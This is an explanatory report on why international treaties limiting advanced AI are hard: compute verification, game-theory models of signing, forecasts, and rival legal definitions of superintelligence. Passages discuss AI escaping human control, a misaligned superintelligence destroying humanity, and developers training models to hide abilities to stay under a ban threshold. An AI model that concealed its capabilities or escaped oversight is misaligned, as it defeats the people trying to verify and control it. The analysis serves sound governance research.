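# Obstacles to international agreements limiting advanced AI: defining superintelligence and verifying compliance

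## What an agreement on AI would have to settle

As of December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI) and a channel for reporting incidents, but not to any limit on AI development. Such limits belong to arms control, a branch of diplomacy that the Cold War powers developed around nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe arms control as using agreements to restrict the development, testing, production, deployment or use of particular weapons, so that war becomes less likely or less harmful. They base the idea on the economist Thomas Schelling's point that one side's loss in war is not always the other's gain, so two enemies can both benefit if each gives up the same thing.

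### Basic terms

Developers train a modern AI model by running a very large amount of text and other data through a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inference is running the finished model, and inference compute is the computation this uses, including any long reasoning before an answer. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements, notes that recent "reasoning models" may have made inference compute much more important. This matters for any rule that counts only training compute.

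A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each defined AGI, and most of their definitions included valuable tasks, performance at or above the human level, a broad scope and some autonomy. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though the exact wording of the definition is in dispute.

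The US executive branch has complicated the vocabulary by using "Super Intelligence", or SI, since September 2026 as its official name for everything that US law calls artificial intelligence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements of their dialogue, in which the White House referred to SI and China's State Council referred to AI. A channel for "SI incidents" therefore need not involve superintelligence.

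### The five parts of an agreement

An arms-control agreement needs a shared reason to sign, a definition of what is being limited, the limit itself, a way to verify compliance, and a response to violations. States might, for example, agree to declare in advance every training run on their territory above a set number of operations, and to let the other parties monitor those runs. Even this simple rule, which bans nothing, raises problems on all five points.

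**A shared reason.** Harack and colleagues list several benefits governments might want from an AI agreement, including trade under common rules, relief from an expensive arms race, less temptation to attack a rival before it pulls ahead, and protection against accidents and misuse. The most likely reason for the declaration rule is early warning. A government that thinks superintelligence is remote will see mostly drawbacks, since foreign monitors would sit close to its best companies' secrets, and could refuse the rule. A government that thinks superintelligence is near, and decisive for whoever gets it first, could also refuse because it may prefer to try to win the race.

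The stakes also affect how much verification an agreement needs. States accepted the Biological Weapons Convention with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. They did not accept the Chemical Weapons Convention until negotiators had worked out how to verify compliance, which took decades. AI looks more like the chemical case, or a harder one. Harack and colleagues expect that its potential strategic value may lead states to demand a high degree of certainty about one another's compliance.

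An agreement that limits training runs would have to define what counts as one. Developers can train a leading model across several data centres, so inspectors would have to tell whether computations at different sites and times belong to the same model. Negotiators would also have to decide whether fine-tuning, a further round of training that shapes a model's behaviour, counts towards the total number of operations. That number is only a proxy for what governments actually worry about, which is what the model can do. A treaty that named superintelligence directly would not need the proxy, but the parties would have to choose among rival definitions and apply one to a system that might not exist yet. Harack and colleagues avoid the problem by not using the terms "frontier AI", "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" in their analysis. In their view, these terms either suit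 other purposes, such as domestic regulation, or depend on technical and philosophical claims, when the issue between states is political impact.

If an agreement limits the compute used to train a model, negotiators have to choose a maximum number of operations. The number must be low enough to cover dangerous models but high enough that monitors aren't overwhelmed by ordinary commercial ones. Any number would soon be outdated, because better algorithms let developers get the same ability from fewer operations, and using more compute at inference can improve a model's results without further training. Negotiators could instead base the limit on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, but they would then argue over whether the tests had found everything.

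**Verification** means collecting and judging evidence on whether the parties are keeping an agreement. Declared training runs are much easier to check than undeclared ones, because inspectors know where to go and have a specific claim to test. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can credibly account for what one team is doing but can hardly demonstrate that no other team exists. Wider access would help, but hosts have reason to refuse it, because inspectors looking for a secret training run might also learn about military systems or trade secrets.

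**A response to breach.** Detection alone does not hold an agreement together. Harack and colleagues explain why with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best jointly by cooperating while each is tempted to cheat. Some made-up payoffs show the mechanism. Let each state get 3 points a round while both comply, and 1 point a round once the agreement has collapsed. A state that cheats in secret gets 5 points a round for as long as the other still complies. Let δ be the probability that the game continues for another round, and let the victim abandon the agreement for good when it discovers the cheating, after k rounds. Complying is then at least as good as cheating if

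δ^k ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2.

With δ = 0.9, the agreement holds with a detection delay of six rounds but fails with a delay of seven. Faster detection makes the agreement easier to sustain even when the penalty stays the same.

The calculation assumes that violations can be punished in later rounds. If a government believes that a single hidden training run could give its rival a permanent lead, it will see little value in a penalty afterwards and will want to catch the run before it finishes. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. How often they have to check depends partly on "break-out time", roughly how long a state would need to make a weapon.

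### Confidence-building measures and domestic rules

Much of what governments call AI diplomacy has only some of these parts. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or a notification, reduces misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capabilities. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the US-China dialogue and incident channel as such measures because they restrain neither side's AI work and include no verification or enforcement. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Fujimoto and Benz think confidence-building measures may suit the present better than arms control, because countries are still working out what they want from AI in national security. The declaration rule resembles a confidence-building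 measure in that it caps nothing, but it binds the parties and gives them a right to inspect.

Unlike a treaty, domestic regulation lets a government bind the companies on its own territory, and send inspectors or go to court, without another state's permission. An AI treaty would depend on such rules, since private companies do most of the training and each signatory would have to make its own companies comply. However, domestic law does little to reassure a rival. A state can show its statutes and prosecutions, but Harack and colleagues observe that it would have great difficulty showing that it was not secretly breaking its own laws.

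Export controls differ from agreements because one state imposes them on another without its consent. Current US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, for example, may slow Chinese developers, but they create no mutual obligation and give neither government information about what the other is building.

### How AI differs from missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked like it from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz recount that experts developed a radiation detector to tell the two apart by their neutron signatures, which differed because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. Trained people on either side could take the measurement and compare it with an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent instrument for AI that detects a harmful outcome before it happens.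 Researchers try to infer a model's behaviour from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet give evidence that experts across the field would accept as conclusive.

Destroying a trained model is also harder to verify than destroying a missile, because a model is a set of files that its owner can copy. The owner can delete one copy in front of witnesses and keep another, and Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove credibly that nobody has copied a piece of data. If a developer openly publishes a large model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, other people can modify it and run it on a small scale with consumer hardware for thousands of dollars. This is one reason Harack and colleagues prefer rules on how developers create models to rules on how people use them.

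Most AI is also civilian. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their contribution to Kreps and colleagues, point out that nuclear technology occupies a fairly narrow niche with infrastructure that outsiders can observe, whereas the military and civilian applications of AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors looking for military AI would have to search a large part of the economy.

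A ban on an AI capability might take effect only after a model with that capability exists. AI developers choose the data, the algorithm and the amount of compute, but they learn much of what the model can do by testing it after training. Missile engineers, by contrast, design for a certain range and payload, then use test flights to check how close they came. Testing an AI model also has limits, because a single success proves that the model has an ability but a few failures do not rule it out.

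Private companies lead the development of AI, a role governments had with nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, warn that companies competing to be first may undervalue national interests. They also warn that AI may have moved on before slow negotiations end, whereas nuclear weapons evolved over decades.

### What AI shares with older cases

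These differences all concern the finished model. The inputs to its development look more familiar. Developers need data, algorithms and compute, but only compute is a physical thing that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power. According to Harack and colleagues, training the largest models in 2025 took tens of thousands of the most advanced chips.

A leading AI chip of the mid-2020s sustains about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 25,000 of them together manage about 10^19. A training run of 10^26 operations would keep them all busy for 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months. A run of that size needs large buildings, a heavy supply of electricity, and chips that a government can try to withhold. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November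 2026 that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, though Bessent ranked it in the company's second tier.

Arms controllers have dealt with physical goods like AI chips before. The naval powers that met in Washington in the early 1920s needed no inspectors, because none of them thought a fleet could be hidden while it was being built. The European Coal and Steel Community pooled the materials of war rather than the weapons. Harack and colleagues cite coal and steel as "roots" of power, on which states can make sturdier agreements than on power itself. With chips, if inspectors know roughly how many a country has and can account for what most of them are doing, the number left over limits the size of any secret project.

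Specialists disagree about how far the resemblance to traditional arms control goes. Kreps and colleagues broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. The two groups differ partly because they have different kinds of agreement in mind. Vaynman and Volpe, who make the fullest case against traditional arms control, start from how hard it is to separate military AI from civilian AI. A rule covering every large training run, whatever its purpose, would not require that distinction, although inspectors would still come close to military and commercial secrets.

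Even with such records, a country could make chips in secret, or its companies could rent them abroad; the US Commerce Department moved in November 2026 to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres for that reason. Developers could also spread the 25,000 chips over many smaller sites, and Harack and colleagues assume in their planning that this will be possible with little loss of efficiency. A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites, but satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to run an existing one for customers.

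## How disagreement about superintelligence affects willingness to sign

Methods for verifying an agreement matter only if governments want one, and what they want depends on what they believe about superintelligence. At least four beliefs matter: whether superintelligence is attainable, how soon it might arrive, whether anyone could control it, and whether the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage. A government can hold almost any combination of these beliefs, though public debate tends to reduce them to whether it takes the subject seriously.

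### What each belief changes

A government that believes superintelligence cannot be built will see no danger for a ban to prevent. It will judge a treaty by what it would lose by signing, and perhaps by whether a rival would lose more.

A government that thinks superintelligence is attainable but decades away has a reason to wait, because it expects to know more later about the danger and how to check compliance. Waiting makes sense only if a treaty will still be possible later. Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that it won't be. He thinks better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could reduce the resources needed for superintelligence, possibly within a few years, until nobody can monitor the projects. On that view, even a government that expects superintelligence to take decades should sign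 early.

A government's willingness to agree to a halt can depend on whether it believes a superintelligence could be controlled. A halt means giving up a large advantage only if the builders could direct what they built. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, would kill them along with everyone else, whereas nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates a global halt.

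The belief that superintelligence would bring a lasting advantage matters mainly to governments that think it can be controlled. If they hold this belief, the leading country has more to gain by racing, while a country that is behind has more to fear from losing and may prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

### An illustration with numbers

The following model uses invented numbers to show how these beliefs interact. Let p be the chance that superintelligence is attainable and r the chance that it escapes control once somebody builds it. Let L = 100 be the loss if it escapes, c = 5 the cost of a halt, and A = 20 the state's gain from racing if superintelligence stays under control. The state signs a halt if

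p·r·L > c + p·(1 − r)·A.

The left side is the expected loss that the halt prevents. The right side is what the state gives up, which is the cost of the halt plus the expected gain from racing.

| State | p | r | Loss prevented | Cost plus gain given up | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | 11 | Signs, with 9 to spare |
| Sceptical | 0.05 | 0.4 | 2 | 5.6 | Refuses, 3.6 short |
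| Confident | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 14.5 | Refuses, 12 short |

The alarmed state could transfer 3.6 of its surplus of 9 to the sceptical state, and both would be willing to sign. That surplus is too small to cover the confident state's shortfall of 12. Scher describes the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain based on such compensation, in which most countries went without nuclear weapons in exchange for access to nuclear power. Miotti would also pressure countries that stay outside a ban, through measures such as export controls and sanctions, but in the model the penalty on the confident state would have to exceed 12.

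Evidence that AI systems escape control could persuade the confident state to sign, but not the sceptical one. The confident state puts p at 0.5, so it would sign once its estimate of r rose above 0.25. The sceptical state puts p at 0.05, so it would only break even on the halt if it were certain that superintelligence would escape.

These results depend heavily on the size of L. If L rises from 100 to 1,000, as it might for someone thinking of human extinction, all three states sign. The model also assumes that everyone complies. If secret projects halved the halt's protection, the alarmed state would avert a loss of 10 but still give up 11, so it would also refuse.

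A depends on a state's chance of winning the race. Suppose that winning is worth 60 and losing to a rival is worth −20. A state with an even chance of winning has an A of 20, the figure used above. A is 44 for a leader with an 80% chance and −4 for a follower with a 20% chance. If both share the alarmed state's beliefs, the margin for signing falls from 9 to 1.8 for the leader and rises to 16.2 for the follower.

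Timing also affects willingness to sign, because a state bears the losses from a halt now and benefits later. If the alarmed state expects superintelligence in 24 years and discounts the future at 3% a year, its margin shrinks from 9 to about 2, and at 5% it refuses to sign.

The model also assumes that the state decides once, with fixed beliefs. A strategy paper by the research organisation RAND, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, starts instead from how little anyone knows about the path to superintelligence. It recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, partly on technology to verify agreements it might later want. A government can support that work without settling on a value of p.

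### The sceptics

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most developed sceptical case on policy. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, predicts that AI will behave like earlier general-purpose technologies. A new capability affects the economy only after companies have built products around it and reorganised their work, so Narayanan, in a set of slides with the same title, expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades". The essay recommends resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, as the main defence against catastrophe. It warns that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

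AI has since taken over much of the work inside AI companies. In September 2026, Narayanan responded to an Anthropic chart of this trend, arguing that the trend brings neither superintelligence nor an "intelligence explosion" close. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have reached that point, and they ship software moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. Narayanan expects research to go the same way, because people will still have to do the parts that nobody can specify as a task. Narayanan thinks even recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI that then does the same, would not necessarily lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks lie outside the AI.

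Some evidence from AI research itself counts against this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as they had previously made in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Salvaggio (2026), who still treats such self-improvement as speculative in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, shortly before selling its shares to the public. The estimate does suggest that AI is already speeding up AI research, which is more than the software comparison would lead one to expect, but it doesn't settle whether the acceleration will continue up to superintelligence.

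Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, has argued for years that large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, will not reach human-level intelligence on their own. But he expects some other design to reach and surpass that level, and thinks engineers can build such machines to stay within objectives that people set. A government that took his advice would resemble the confident state more than the sceptical one.

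### The warners

More than 20 researchers published a warning about automated AI research in September 2026. They included AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder. They argue that AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will complete months-long research projects on its own by mid-2028. The researchers fear that society could fail to adapt in time, people could lose control of AI, and checks on power could weaken. They want governments to prepare now, because governments may be unable to act once an intelligence explosion has begun.

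MIRI and ControlAI want to halt advanced AI development. Scher argues that it should stop early because nobody knows which level of capability is dangerous, and he compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. Racing ahead of China instead might leave American companies only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. Miotti adds that developers don't understand how their systems work inside, and that capabilities are growing much faster than research into controlling them.

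Miotti concludes that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building superintelligence. This follows if every government believes that control would fail. The state in the model that is confident of keeping control does have an interest in building it, and telling that state that losing control would be catastrophic won't change its mind unless it also comes to think that losing control is likely.

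The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes six of their theses. These include the claims that advanced AI spreads slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. The paper also disputes their claim that people can keep AI safe by controlling it, without first giving it the right goals. The two camps therefore disagree about both p and r, and a government that changed its mind about one could still reject a halt because of the other.

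### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives results from a panel that answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting events. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it does. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

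- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 on the same assumption. A footnote to the results defines AGI differently, as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so it isn't entirely clear which definition the panel had in mind.

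Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives much earlier dates for an easier milestone, "minimal AGI", meaning an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expected full AGI, which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI, and placed superintelligence beyond that. In November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at a provisional 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

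*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Anthropic's staff see more of the technology than most people do, but they also chose to work at a company whose business depends on its progress.

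These dates conflict less than they seem to, because making one brilliant discovery is a different achievement from beating nearly every professional at an acceptable price. However, none of the three forecasts is about superintelligence, and none includes an estimate of r, the belief on which the alarmed and confident states differ.

Recent experience favours the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The starkest example was in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, an earlier report on the institute's panel by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), the median expert forecast was a 60% chance that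 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. But Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption applies best to these economic effects.

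Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Governments that take expert advice in good faith can therefore end up with very different values of p.

### What governments have said

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US President Donald Trump called SI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) uses the Turkish for "globalist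 regulation". "Robust" would cover strict domestic rules as well as treaties, while "globalist" suggests international rules.

The "globalist" version fits earlier White House statements. When the United States and China agreed on their AI dialogue in September, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over the technology. At APEC, Trump expressed pride that the United States leads the world in AI, which suggests that he assigns A a high value and sees a good chance of winning it.

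At the summit, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In July he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards. A country that is somewhat behind in a race has more to gain from common limits, as the follower in the model does, but the speeches don't show whether this influenced Xi. He did not propose slowing down. IANS quotes him at the same summit describing AI as one of the "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urging wider use of it.

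On 30 November UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, a principle that Britain wants to put into a "Manchester Compact" next year. The UK Prime Minister's Office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Burnham warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Of these leaders' views, his is the closest to that of the researchers who warn of an intelligence explosion.

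A government's support for human control of AI is weak evidence that it would accept a halt to development, because governments that expect to keep control can endorse the same wording as those that fear losing it.

### Whether a sceptic loses anything by signing

Governments that doubt superintelligence is possible may still have reason to sign a ban. They lose nothing by signing if they are right, and the ban may prevent a catastrophe if they are wrong. In the model, this argument holds when c is zero. A low p reduces the danger and the gain from racing by the same proportion, so p cancels out and the condition for signing becomes r·L > (1 − r)·A. A state therefore signs whenever its r is above one-sixth, and the sceptical state, with an r of 0.4, would sign.

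In practice c is not zero, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and a treaty has to restrict things that do. The treaty that Scher describes would ban training runs above a compute threshold and monitor medium-sized ones. Countries would move AI chips above a cut-off of around eight Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $200,000 to $300,000, into facilities that an international agency could monitor. The treaty would also ban some AI research, and Scher considers that ban hard to verify. These restrictions would burden a sceptical state from the first day. In the model, such a state accepts a cost of up to 1.4, so the cost of the halt would have to be less than a third of the one assumed above.

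Kapoor and Narayanan describe such drawbacks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026. They focus mainly on government efforts to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. To enforce this, a government would need to license new models and restrict open-weight ones, which anyone can download, and this would mostly burden people who had done no harm. They cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

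They also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, because the techniques are well known and rivals match the best models within months. Miotti and Scher argue that the supply of advanced chips is such a bottleneck, because it depends on a few companies and, by Scher's estimate, about three factories. Both claims can be true, since controlling chips does little to stop people from using a model that is already public but can stop them from training a much larger one. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about cost still applies to a halt, because ordinary businesses use the same chips.

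A sceptic might give up much less under a narrower ban. In the September 2026 note, Narayanan calls fully closed-loop self-improvement, with no human involvement, a more important and more tractable target for regulation than either compute thresholds or superintelligence. Narayanan thinks people should stay involved anyway, to remain in control. OpenAI has also written that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely. Such a ban would address the process that Hinton and Bengio fear while leaving most AI work alone, though inspectors would have to establish how much of a company's research is still directed by people.

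### Bans on weapons that states did not want

States have sometimes banned weapons they saw little use for. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its military doubted that biological weapons would be reliable in battle. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 prohibits the hostile use of large-scale techniques for altering nature, such as changing the weather. The United States had seeded clouds over supply routes during the Vietnam War, with doubtful results, and no army depended on the method. Both treaties allowed peaceful research. In the model, A and c were both small, so even a modest danger justified signing.

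Low military value was only one reason states agreed to ban biological weapons. The nuclear powers also wanted to keep a cheap weapon of mass destruction away from poorer countries, and many people found germ warfare abhorrent. Not every party shared the American view that biological weapons had little military use. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. States later banned chemical weapons too, although those had proved useful in war.

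AI as a whole fits the 1970s pattern badly. Scher points out that not everyone yet regards it as dangerous, and that its perceived benefits are far larger than those of other things that treaties have restricted. When governments agreed in 1987 to phase out CFCs, the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, the market for them was worth around $10 billion a year. Scher compares this with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in 2025, but a company's value and a market's annual sales are different quantities. A fairer comparison is with AI companies' revenue, which Todd puts at $100 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic alone by July 2026.

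Governments could still come to see superintelligence as they see biological weapons. If nobody could control it, it would be useless as a weapon, and Scher and Miotti are trying to persuade governments of this. But governments would have to accept it about the next stage of a technology they are now spending heavily to promote. The Soviet biological weapons programme also suggests that a rival could sign the ban while privately believing that it could control a superintelligence.

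## Competing definitions of superintelligence and what each would cover

Governments that wanted to ban superintelligence would have to agree on what the word means. Most existing definitions come from people who wanted to think about the future of AI or measure its progress. Only two are part of proposed legal bans, one in MIRI's draft treaty and one in a bill that two members of the US Congress unveiled in September 2026.

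### The main definitions

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the earliest influential definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good needed a definition this strong to argue that such a machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine would design better machines than people can.

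In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Most later definitions are variations on this one.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. The other axis grades performance:

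- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

A general system at the top level is an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide human intelligence into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and speed, and give each a tenth of the total score. They keep Bostrom's wording for superintelligence.

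The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

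*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines ASI as AI whose thinking is so far beyond human level that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

The US bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two parts, and the bill would ban any system that meets either one. The first part covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range" of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The second covers AI able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

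### How many tasks

All the definitions except the US executive branch's, which is discussed later, require a superintelligence to be good at many things. They differ on how many, which matters because AI models have uneven abilities. For example, a hypothetical model might beat every human at 12 of 20 representative cognitive tasks, match a typical expert at 5, and do worse than an average adult at 3.

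Good's definition excludes this model, because "all" means 20 out of 20. Bostrom's "virtually all" and the 2025 statement's "essentially all" presumably exclude it too, though neither text specifies whether 18 or 19 would be enough. Morris and colleagues expect an ASI to do "a wide range of tasks" better than any human, and a rival government could argue that 12 is a wide range. The model would probably be illegal under the first part of the Sanders-Casar definition, because it matches or exceeds some human standard on 17 tasks.

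A developer could also easily avoid a definition that strictly requires "all", as Good's does, by leaving its model bad at chess. A looser phrase such as "a broad range" would prevent this, but somebody would have to decide case by case whether a model's range is broad enough.

### Compared with whom

If a million people practise some skill, 100,000 of them are better than a system at the 90th percentile, 10,000 are better than one at the 99th, and none are better than a superhuman system. All three systems could reasonably be called expert, so a treaty that used "expert" without specifying a percentile could be read as setting its threshold anywhere in this very large range.

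The choice of comparison group matters as much as the percentile. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English writing against people who are literate and fluent in English. Hendrycks and colleagues use one well-educated adult as the standard for everything. Bostrom's 2014 definition refers only to "humans", but in 1998 he compared superintelligence with "the best human brains". The Sanders-Casar summary refers to "human cognitive performance" without specifying whose. If that means an average adult's performance, a model could qualify as superintelligent years before it rivalled leading specialists.

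Large organisations can do things that no individual can. A model slightly better than the best person in every field might still be weaker than a company with 10,000 skilled employees, and far weaker than a government. MIRI's definition does set a standard above the ability of any individual, because an AI that tried to destroy humanity would have to overcome the people and institutions trying to stop it.

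Bostrom's forms of superintelligence include a mind that does everything a human can, but much faster, and a very large group of lesser minds working together. A model no better than a good specialist could therefore qualify if its owner ran a million copies of it, so under this definition, whether a country has a superintelligence depends partly on how many chips it has.

### Abilities that a small change would add

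Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone has put it to use. The Sanders-Casar summary also includes what a system could do after an easy modification. Without this provision, a developer could train a model almost to the threshold, or train it to hide or refuse certain tasks, and keep the last step ready for later.

The word "easily" is hard to apply because it has no scale. Modifications include fine-tuning, connecting the model to other software, and letting it reason for longer before it answers. If a model cost $100 million to train, another $100,000 of training would be easy for its developer but might take expertise that few others have. Inspectors would also have to judge modifications that nobody had tried. If a new technique could make older models much more capable, models that were legal at release could become illegal without any change to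 their files.

### What a system can do and what it could cause

Good, Bostrom and the AGI researchers define superintelligence by its performance at tasks, while MIRI's definition and the second part of the Sanders-Casar definition concern its effect on the world. Definitions based on effects have the advantage of describing what people fear. They exclude a system that is brilliant at proving theorems but couldn't threaten anyone, and a government that doubts AI could ever destroy humanity might see little harm in banning AI that can.

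But whether a model could cause a catastrophe depends partly on its circumstances. It might be able to cause one if it had money, internet access and people willing to do laboratory work for it, but not if it were confined to an isolated computer. A model might also fall back below the threshold if governments fixed most weaknesses in their software and screened orders for synthetic DNA. Inspectors couldn't test for this ability directly, because a full demonstration would be a catastrophe, so they would have to infer the danger from lesser abilities.

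MIRI's draft deals with this by making the definition almost irrelevant to enforcement. Any AI development that breaks the treaty's training limits without its agency's authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An inspector would need to prove only that the training run was too large. The draft also bans work that "materially advance[s]" towards ASI, on the stated ground that nobody knows when further progress would produce it. The presumption makes the rule much easier to apply, but governments would have to accept a ban on many models that nobody thinks could destroy humanity.

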